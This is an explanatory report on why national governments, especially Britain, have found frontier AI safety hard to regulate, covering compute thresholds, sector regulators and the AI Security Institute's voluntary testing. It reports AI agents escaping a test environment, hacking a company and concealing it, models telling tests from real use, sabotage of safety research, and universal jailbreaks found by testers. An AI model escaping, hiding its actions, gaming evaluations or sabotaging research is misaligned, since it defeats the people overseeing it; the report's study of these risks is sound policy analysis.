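# Why national governments have found AI safety hard to regulate

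## What governments are trying to regulate, and why it is difficult

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese, build them. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, governments in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia have tried to write safety rules for these models. Most attempts have ended in delay, in a narrower law than the first draft, in withdrawal, or in rules that no public body can enforce.

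### What lawmakers mean by "AI safety"

The term "AI safety" has no settled legal meaning. According to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the House of Commons, the British government has taken it to mean the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Rough adds that researchers still disagree about what the risks are and how likely. Some focus on the model itself, while others hold that safety depends on where and how people use it, which would favour rules for hospitals or banks more than rules for models.

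The most concrete worry about frontier models is deliberate misuse. A model that writes working code can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack with a pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It cites a competition in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The evidence is uneven, since criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI, but nobody knows how far the need for materials still holds back people trying to make such weapons.

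Loss of human control is the most disputed of the risks. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In the summer of 2026, lawmakers had a smaller but real case to debate. Rough recounts that during an internal OpenAI evaluation, AI agents broke out of the test environment and got online, then hacked Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to conceal what they had done.

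Accidents in ordinary use get less attention, though they can happen without an attacker or a system escaping human control. Models invent facts, write faulty code and give bad advice. Because a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in one can affect every product built on it.

### The tools

A government's options run from accepting a company's promise to ordering it to switch a model off.

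| Tool | How it works | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A company promises in public to test or limit its models; no law obliges it to keep its word | The company's goodwill |
| Duty to disclose | The developer must publish or hand over safety plans, test results and reports of incidents; the law may also protect whistleblowers | A statute, and staff who can judge what arrives |
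| Pre-release testing | An outside body evaluates a model before the public can use it | Access to the model, and expert testers |
| Licensing | A company may not train or release a model without a permit | A regulator, and a standard for saying no |
| Liability | People whom a model has harmed can sue | Courts that can connect the harm to somebody's decision |
| Power to halt | An official can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model | Statutory power, and jurisdiction over the company |

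Much of current practice falls in the first row. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the threshold at which a company must act.

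A powerful government can influence how AI companies release their models just by asking. *AISN #77*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before its public launch in July 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. A country that hosts none of these companies could hardly count on the same cooperation.

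Liability can be hard to establish when one company trained the model, another built the application and a third deployed it, because a court may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), criticised British law for leaving developers far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often worse placed to spot a risk. An order to halt can stop a model that runs on the developer's servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

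### Three obstacles and two rival explanations

Institutional capacity means having both people who understand the models and statutory powers, which are legal powers granted by legislation. A state can have one without the other. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has expert staff who test models. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that companies' cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release. The underlying problem is information asymmetry, meaning that developers know more about their models than governments can find out. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. They also have internal models stronger than anything on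 sale. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building their own, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Technical uncertainty would remain even if companies opened their files. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and researchers often cannot trace how it turns an input into an output. Manufacturers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet offer any comparable assurance for AI. Passing a test does not prove that a model is safe, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use. Measurement also seems to be getting harder. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose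 full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". This makes laws difficult to draft, because a statute must define what it covers and there is no agreed measure of danger to use in the definition.

The third obstacle is the pace of the industry. The best models improve from month to month, and a company that holds one back for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar pressure when they see AI as a strategic asset and suspect that other countries will not slow down.

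Two other explanations have less to do with the technology than these three. The first is dependence on foreign developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a government elsewhere bars a model from its market, it denies its own firms the product without stopping anyone from building it. The second explanation is lack of political will: governments could legislate but choose not to, because they hope for investment and growth or want to avoid a quarrel with the companies or their home state. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the British approach as focused on the growth benefits of AI, though it credits the government with steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security.

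The explanations predict different things. If the main obstacle is capacity, countries that hire experts and give them powers should do better than those that do not. If it is dependence, the United States and China should have much less trouble than everyone else. If it is technical uncertainty, drafts should stall over definitions, and if it is pace, rules should be out of date on the day they take effect. Politics is the simpler explanation when a workable bill fails because a government changed its priorities or called an election. Ministers' stated reasons are weak evidence for or against any of these explanations, since a minister who does not want a law can always cite uncertainty.

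### Acting too early or too late

Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for a technology's tendency to change faster than the laws meant to govern it. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. One useful measure of how fast AI is changing is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer). Models without that ability have gained 6 points a year. Fourteen points is about the difference between GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, and o1, its leading model that December. If the trend holds, a law that takes three years from first draft to first enforcement will apply to models that score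 about 42 points higher than those available when drafting began. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

The pacing problem most affects rules that name a technique, a number or a type of product. More general laws can stay relevant even if they change slowly. A duty to take reasonable care, for example, can last for decades because it mentions no technology.

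Governments face a second difficulty that faster legislation would not remove. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can easily change how it develops, but nobody yet knows which effects will need correcting. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring choices that stay easy to reverse. The release of an open-weight model is nearly impossible to reverse, and even a closed model becomes hard to withdraw once hospitals and banks depend on it.

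Bengio and colleagues describe a narrower version of the problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful rules if they act on thin evidence, but they may leave the public exposed if they wait for proof. Such evidence can also become outdated quickly, as their own assessment shows. Drawing on work published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. The OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment within months of the assessment's publication.

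The dilemma is worse for some regulatory tools than for others. A licensing scheme based on a mistaken idea of the risk could keep useful products off the market for years. But a duty to report incidents does little harm if the fears turn out to be exaggerated, and it produces the missing evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to take measures that gather such evidence.

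### How a compute threshold works, and why it ages

There is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so several governments have used the amount of computation used to train it instead. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶.

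A developer can estimate where a model will fall before training begins. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in about six operations for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data: two when the model makes a prediction, and four when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data:

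6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Such a model is well above the lower threshold but only a little over a third of the way to the higher one. To cross 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need about 42 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a real model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which cites Meta's own report. Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because the compute figure is available early and requires no evaluation of the model, and because the thresholds spare small firms.

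Training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this progress as the most widely discussed threat to compute thresholds, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1-405B took, partly by using only a fraction of the parameters for each token. V3 was released five months after Llama and scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, compared with Llama's 129. The margins of error overlap, so V3 may be no better, but a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers Llama and not V3, even though V3 is at least about as capable.

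Computation used when a model runs is not counted at all. A developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation when it runs. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released less than a month after it, scores 140. This approach is also getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023.

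Distillation is another gap in rules that rely on training-compute thresholds. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model keeps much of the large one's performance, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes. The small model's training run can stay far below the threshold even though the large model's run may have crossed it.

Raising the compute threshold would not solve this problem. GPT-5 led the index when it came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed the strongest model at the time. A fixed threshold also continues to cover older models after newer ones have overtaken them. Llama 3.1-405B will always be above 10²⁵, even though Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had outscored it by 142 to 129 by April 2026.

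Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, but are not enough on their own to regulate AI. A legislature can also leave the threshold to secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers or agencies make under powers in an act, so that they can change it without a new statute. Someone in government then has to know enough about the models near the threshold to decide where to set it.

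## Britain's 2023 plan to rely on existing regulators

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative science and technology secretary, published Britain's plan for regulating AI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out policy for comment, proposed that existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, under the laws they already enforced. The government would give them a common set of principles. The plan involved no new law, so it had no compute threshold.

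### Five principles without legal force

The principles cover most of what people usually ask of AI systems:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and somebody should assess and manage its risks throughout its life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, and regulators should be able to learn enough to do their work.
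- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights or discriminate unfairly.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Ministers issued these principles to regulators without statutory force. They expected to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without it. Even under that duty, a regulator could have considered a principle and decided that its sector needed no action.

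A British regulator can do only what its statute permits, so the missing duty mattered. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a review of the plan by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, also warned that regulators might have to neglect or even ignore the principles where these seemed to conflict with their existing duties.

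The government also avoided a legal definition of AI, and instead described it by two characteristics that make it difficult to regulate. The first is adaptivity. Developers train AI systems on data instead of programming every step, and the systems can make inferences that nobody planned, which makes their results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems act without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. Each regulator could turn this description into a working definition for its own field. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, plainly fit the description, but this meant only that a set of non-binding principles applied to them.

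Ministers thought that rigid definitions would soon be out of date and that heavy requirements would discourage investment. They also argued that risk depends on use, so a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. They did not want to label whole sectors as dangerous, since some uses within them, such as AI that looks for surface scratches on power station machinery, are fairly low risk. They expected a new AI regulator to confuse businesses and get in the way of bodies that already understood their sectors. Instead, a team inside government would watch for risks that fell between regulators' remits and help the regulators coordinate.

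The government admitted in the white paper itself that general-purpose models did not fit this scheme. It wrote that large language models were unlikely to be "directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", because one model can serve a search engine, a law firm and a hospital. It still judged specific action "premature", but it suggested one possible measure, a legal duty to report the training of models above a certain size, and asked for views on using compute as a tool of governance.

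### The 2024 response

Eleven months later, after the Bletchley summit on AI safety, the government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the comments it had received. The response kept the principles but still did not put them into law. It also included £10 million to help regulators build expertise in AI, part of a package of more than £100 million, of which £80 million went to nine research hubs.

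The government wrote to 13 regulators, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, asking each to publish its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. It asked a product safety office inside the business department to do the same. Ministers wanted to see what risks each had found in its sector, what it was doing about them, whether it had the skills it needed, and what it planned for the next 12 months. This was a sensible way to find out how prepared the regulators were, but it came a year after the government had given them the job.

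The more important change concerned what the government called "highly capable general-purpose AI", which most people now call frontier models. The government said these systems had the "least coverage by existing regulation while presenting some of the greatest potential risk". It accepted that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train them. Existing law mostly applies to whoever deploys a system. The government therefore set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing these models.

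The government set no date for binding rules. It would introduce them once it understood the risks well enough, if capabilities kept growing very fast and voluntary measures no longer matched the risk. The law firm DAC Beachcroft noted that ministers were expected to publish an update by the end of 2024, but a general election in July removed them from office first.

### A worked case: a model that could help with an attack

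Suppose that in 2024 an American company offers a general-purpose model to the British public through an app, and to British businesses as a component for their own products. Outside researchers find that a persistent user with little training can get real help from it in planning an attack with a pathogen. Nobody has yet used it that way. Could a British regulator make the company fix or withdraw the model?

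The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, even if nobody has suffered a loss. The UK government cited the ICO's enforcement against organisations that use AI as evidence that existing law covers some uses of AI. The ICO could ask whether the company had trained its model on personal data lawfully, but instructions for growing a pathogen are not personal data. The ICO would need to find a separate breach, and the company could fully remedy that breach without making the model less useful to an attacker.

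Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks and search engines to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services, including terrorist content. Ofcom can fine a service for inadequate precautions even if no attack has taken place. These duties took effect only in March 2025. If somebody posted the model's answers on a social network, Ofcom could enforce the network's duties. But the act, as passed, barely applied to a chatbot that answers one person in private and does not search the web.

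The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against AI developers directly. Its 2023 review of foundation models noted that competition and consumer law binds the companies that build AI as well as those that deploy it. If a developer wrongly assured customers that its model could not help with weapons, the CMA could pursue it for misleading them, which might force it to correct its advertising. The CMA would have much weaker grounds to act against a company that had made no such promise, and it has no general power to judge whether a model is safe.

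The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has strong powers over banks, insurers and other financial firms, and could step in if a bank used the model in a way that broke its rules. An act of 2023 also lets the Treasury designate an important supplier to the financial sector, which then comes under financial regulators' supervision. But the Treasury can do this only if a failure of the supplier's service could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, which is unrelated to whether a model helps someone with a pathogen. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can require a manufacturer to take an unsafe medical device off the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. If a start-up had built a diagnostic tool on the model, the MHRA could remove the tool, but the model itself is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical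 purpose.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, has the power that looks most promising. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect both their staff and the public from risks created by the way they run their business. Without waiting for an accident, an inspector can prohibit an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury. To use this power against the model, the HSE would have to argue that the risk of a stranger's later crime arises from the way the company runs its business. That would be a novel reading of the act, and harder still to apply to a company that trains and runs its models in America. The HSE also oversees British laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so it could hinder an attacker who needed such a laboratory.

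All six could probably have found a reason to write to the company, but none had clear authority to order it to remove the dangerous capability or to stop offering the model until it had done so. They might not have known about the problem, since no British law required the developer to report what its own tests had found. The police could pursue a person who was preparing an attack, and ministers could ask the company for help, but the company could refuse.

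According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, many British regulators are equipped to examine a technology only when somebody sells or uses it. The institute recommended that the government consider giving regulators a common set of powers, including some that apply to developers before they release a technology. It also recommended requiring developers of foundation models to report to the government.

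The law is also unclear after harm has occurred. In 2024 the UK government described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against an applicant because of biased data in the foreign model. The law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible and, in limited circumstances, the supplier. The foreign company, which is best able to fix the fault, might face no claim. The government used the example to show that this way of assigning liability could put firms off adopting AI.

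### Money and skills

The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with other technologies on which public safety depends. It found that regulators in civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail receive tens of millions of pounds or more a year, and it expected AI to need similar funding. The £10 million that the government offered seven months later was small by that standard. The government intended the money for research and shared tools, but an equal split among the 14 bodies that ministers had asked for plans would have given each about £700,000. In 2023 the same government had put £100 million into the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI.

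Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities*, wondered whether the money would satisfy critics who thought the government had been "too slow" to equip regulators. It did not satisfy the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that had been examining AI governance since October 2022. In its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2024, the committee called the £10m "clearly insufficient" (LBC, *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*, 2024). The MPs were worried by the gap between this sum and the money major developers can command, and wanted the next government to provide support "commensurate to the scale of the task".

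The shortage of skills was harder to fix than the shortage of money. The government's research for the white paper had found possible gaps at many regulators. Some lacked people who understood the technology, and some lacked people who knew how companies in their sector were using it. Regulators were competing for staff with an industry that had already hired many of the experts. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 21% of people with new AI doctorates went to work in industry in 2004, and by 2020 almost 70% did. In 2024 ministers said they would look at more flexible pay for specialists.

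The science department had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of that year, including those at AISI. It planned to exceed 270 in 2024. This suggests that the British state could find AI experts when it decided to pay for them. But it put them in a ministry and a research institute, neither of which could give orders to a developer, while the regulators with legal powers had far fewer resources.

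UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the committee supported regulation by sector but thought AI was changing quickly enough for gaps to open in regulators' ability to protect the public. The committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if gaps appeared. The MPs also asked ministers to publish their analysis of where regulators' powers fell short, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable*. Without that analysis, Parliament could not easily tell which powers were missing.

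### Where the government's case holds

The argument that sector regulators know their fields is most convincing where the regulator is already strong. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the law firm AWO to examine three potentially harmful uses of AI, assuming the government's plans had gone ahead. AWO's ratings for the three uses differ sharply.

| Use of AI | Legal requirements to consider in advance | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person harmed enforce their rights? |
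|---|---|---|---|
| Managing shifts at work | Limited | Unlikely | Impractical |
| Analysing biometric data in a mortgage application | Medium | Medium | Practical |
| Advising benefit claimants through a government chatbot | Low | Very unlikely | Practical |

The mortgage applicant does best because the FCA concentrates on one sector and a free ombudsman handles complaints. It would be odd to take mortgages away from the FCA because a lender had started using AI, and a new regulator would take years to learn what the FCA already knows. Much the same is true of medical devices, where the MHRA began work on AI in 2021, well before the white paper.

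Shift workers depend on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which have to cover the whole economy. AWO concluded that it was "not realistic" to expect them to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably, because they lacked the powers, money and information. It added that they had not always used the powers they had. No regulator has overall charge of recruitment, policing or benefits administration either. Benefit claimants can appeal against a decision afterwards, but they would depend on the ICO to prevent the harm, and the ICO regulates public bodies lightly.

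The government was also planning to loosen one of the laws its approach relied on. A data protection bill then before Parliament would have allowed organisations to make many more decisions about people by computer alone, provided the person affected could contest the result. That bill fell at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made similar changes.

The claim that early law would soon be outdated is true of some kinds of law. An act passed in March 2023 with a list of risky techniques or a fixed compute threshold would probably have needed amending by the following year. That objection does not apply to the "due regard" duty, which mentioned no technology and left the details to regulators. It barely applies to a power to demand a developer's test results, since that power works just as well when the tests change. Ministers had good reasons to avoid detailed rules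 about models, but they used the same reasons to put off the general powers.

The UK government also assumed that it could act quickly once it had evidence. It wrote in 2023 that Britain's "strong sovereign parliamentary system" reliably allows targeted measures when a problem emerges. Constitutionally, a government with a majority can pass a short bill in weeks, but a minister has to want the bill and find time for it in the parliamentary programme. By February 2024 the government had described a gap in the law but still chose to wait.

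### What remains in 2026

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but it left the sector approach in place for everything else. The white paper's principles still have no statutory basis. *United Kingdom*, the law firm Ashurst's guide to British AI policy, describes regulation by sector as the default pending changes to the law.

The pressure on regulators has shifted towards growth. In January 2025 the government adopted an "AI Opportunities Action Plan", which kept the sector approach and told regulators to do more to encourage innovation. According to a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the plan suggested that a regulator could be "sidelined and overridden" if it resolved an issue in favour of protecting people's rights rather than innovation.

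The next step was a set of regulatory sandboxes, an idea already in the white paper. In a sandbox, a company can try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The FCA had run one for years, with more than 800 businesses, and estimated that it got their products to market 40% faster on average. For AI, ministers in 2023 preferred a version in which officials would mostly advise companies on the existing rules. The AI Growth Lab, which the science department proposed in October 2025, went further. Wired-Gov's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025) describes temporary exemptions from regulation, with strict oversight. The department asked which rules should be off-limits and how to make a change permanent after a successful trial. *AI Growth Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that the department had not decided whether government or a lead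 regulator should run the trials.

The Regulating for Growth Bill is meant to supply the legal powers. On 13 May 2026, ministers announced it in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's annual legislative programme, and they expected to introduce it over the following months. The bill would let companies test new technologies on the live market under relaxed rules, and Pinsent Masons' *King’s Speech* reports that some requirements could end permanently if a trial went well. *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that departments would also get new powers to revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome.

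In 2026 ministers announced that the bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to promote economic growth (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill*). In 2023 ministers had expected to give regulators a statutory duty to consider safety, fairness and the other AI principles. MLex judged in *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* that the 2026 legislative programme left the broader questions of AI regulation unresolved.

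Sandboxes may well be useful to a hospital that wants to try a diagnostic tool, or to a regulator that wants to see how its rules work in practice. But they do little about the gap the government described in 2024, because they suspend existing rules, few of which apply to developers of general-purpose models.

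## The UK AI Security Institute and testing by consent

AISI has the experts that Britain's regulators lack, but it needs a developer's consent to examine a model before release and cannot delay the release, whatever its staff find. From late 2024, the leading American developers usually consented. In September 2026, Anthropic released a model without showing it to AISI first. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them.

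### How the institute began

In April 2023, a month after the white paper, ministers announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. They wanted it to help Britain build and adopt large models as well as make them safe, but it soon focused mainly on safety. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute back to this meeting. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". In June he announced that all three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

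The taskforce had almost nobody who could use that access. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, he found one frontier AI researcher working full-time in the science department. He recruited from universities and from the companies themselves. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and describes its design as "like a startup in the government", had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. It tops up ordinary civil service salaries with an allowance for technical skills. By 2025 it was advertising its most senior research posts at up to about £145,000, more than half of it allowance, which is very good pay for a civil servant but far less than a frontier developer can offer.

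Sunak announced the institute's creation in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where he was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft that governments should have a part in testing new models before and after release. The commitment was voluntary and did not specify how long testers would have, what kind of access they would get, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

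### The first dispute over access

Those gaps caused trouble within six months. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. One difficulty is that developers often change a model until shortly before launch, so an early test may cover a different version from the one released, and a late test leaves no time for fixes. A company may also fear that its secrets will leak, or that every other government will ask for the same access. Sunak had presented Bletchley as a landmark agreement, but the companies had not taken on any particular obligation, so none of them had broken a rule.

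When AISI published its first results that May, it declined to name the five models it had tested, all of them already in public use.

Access improved in the autumn of 2024. The British and American governments had agreed in April to work together on testing, and their institutes ran their first joint pre-release test on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October. On AISI's "apprentice" level cyber tasks, the new Claude succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best other model in the comparison. The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1, released that December.

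Testing by consent also has advantages that a legal power might not bring. An inspector with a warrant might get a company's files but would probably not get much help from its engineers. In 2025 OpenAI gave British testers prototypes, versions of its systems with safeguards removed, and details of how the safeguards worked. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed some of them. In the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the aim as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used".

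In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also partnered with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the American research group AI Now Institute interpreted the changes as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models themselves have cyber vulnerabilities. Ministers still worried about loss of control, however. In a letter about the institute that year, Kyle told Parliament that the risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

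### Staff and money

By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many as in May 2024. In October 2025 the science department published spending plans that give AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation will slightly reduce what £60 million buys each year, while models are taking longer to test, because an agent that can work for hours needs tasks that last for hours.

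Ministers changed their minds a year later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million for AISI on top of the £240 million planned for the four years from 2026/27. Lack of money therefore explains little of AISI's difficulty in getting access to models, though it may limit how many models the institute can test thoroughly.

The Treasury's package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but the government will be relying on the two companies for a large donation while asking them to submit their models to a test they can refuse.

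### What the tests measure

Much of AISI's work measures what a model could do to help someone cause harm. Testers give the model questions and tasks, then count how many it completes. In May 2024, several of the five unnamed models answered chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They also completed simple cyber challenges meant for secondary school pupils, but struggled with those meant for university students.

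Models' cyber abilities have advanced well beyond school exercises in the two years since then. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on tests of more than 30 frontier systems, put the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. In spring 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks, the second model to do so. Real networks have defenders who may notice an intruder, so success in a simulation does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded bank.

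In other tests, the testers attack a model's safeguards, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets the model to answer a wide range of harmful requests it should refuse. AISI has found one in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies greatly. Its experts took about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse. With another model, released six months later, they took more than seven hours, and safeguards that strong would stop many amateurs.

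AISI also tests how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. In April 2026 it published work on whether frontier models would sabotage AI safety research that a developer used them to do. The question matters more as developers hand over parts of their research to models, because a model that quietly did poor safety work could leave faults in its successor.

Outsiders can run some of these tests because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But AISI says the work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods. It has good reason to withhold, for example, the questions that a good pathogen adviser must answer, but the secrecy makes it hard for Parliament or other researchers to judge how demanding a test was.

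### Why a pass is not proof

Suppose that testers put 300 dangerous requests to a model and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

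If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that, and a model that fails 1% of the time would produce 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

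The calculation can also understate the possible failure rate because it assumes that the trials are independent. They are not if the 300 requests consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each. If the wording hardly affects the model's answers, the testers have really run 30 trials, and the failure rate could be nearly 10%.

Judging a model by its average failure rate in tests also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ordinary users may ask for things that no tester thought of. Attackers look for a request that works, and once one finds it, others can copy it. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the danger, because people who know that request may succeed almost every time.

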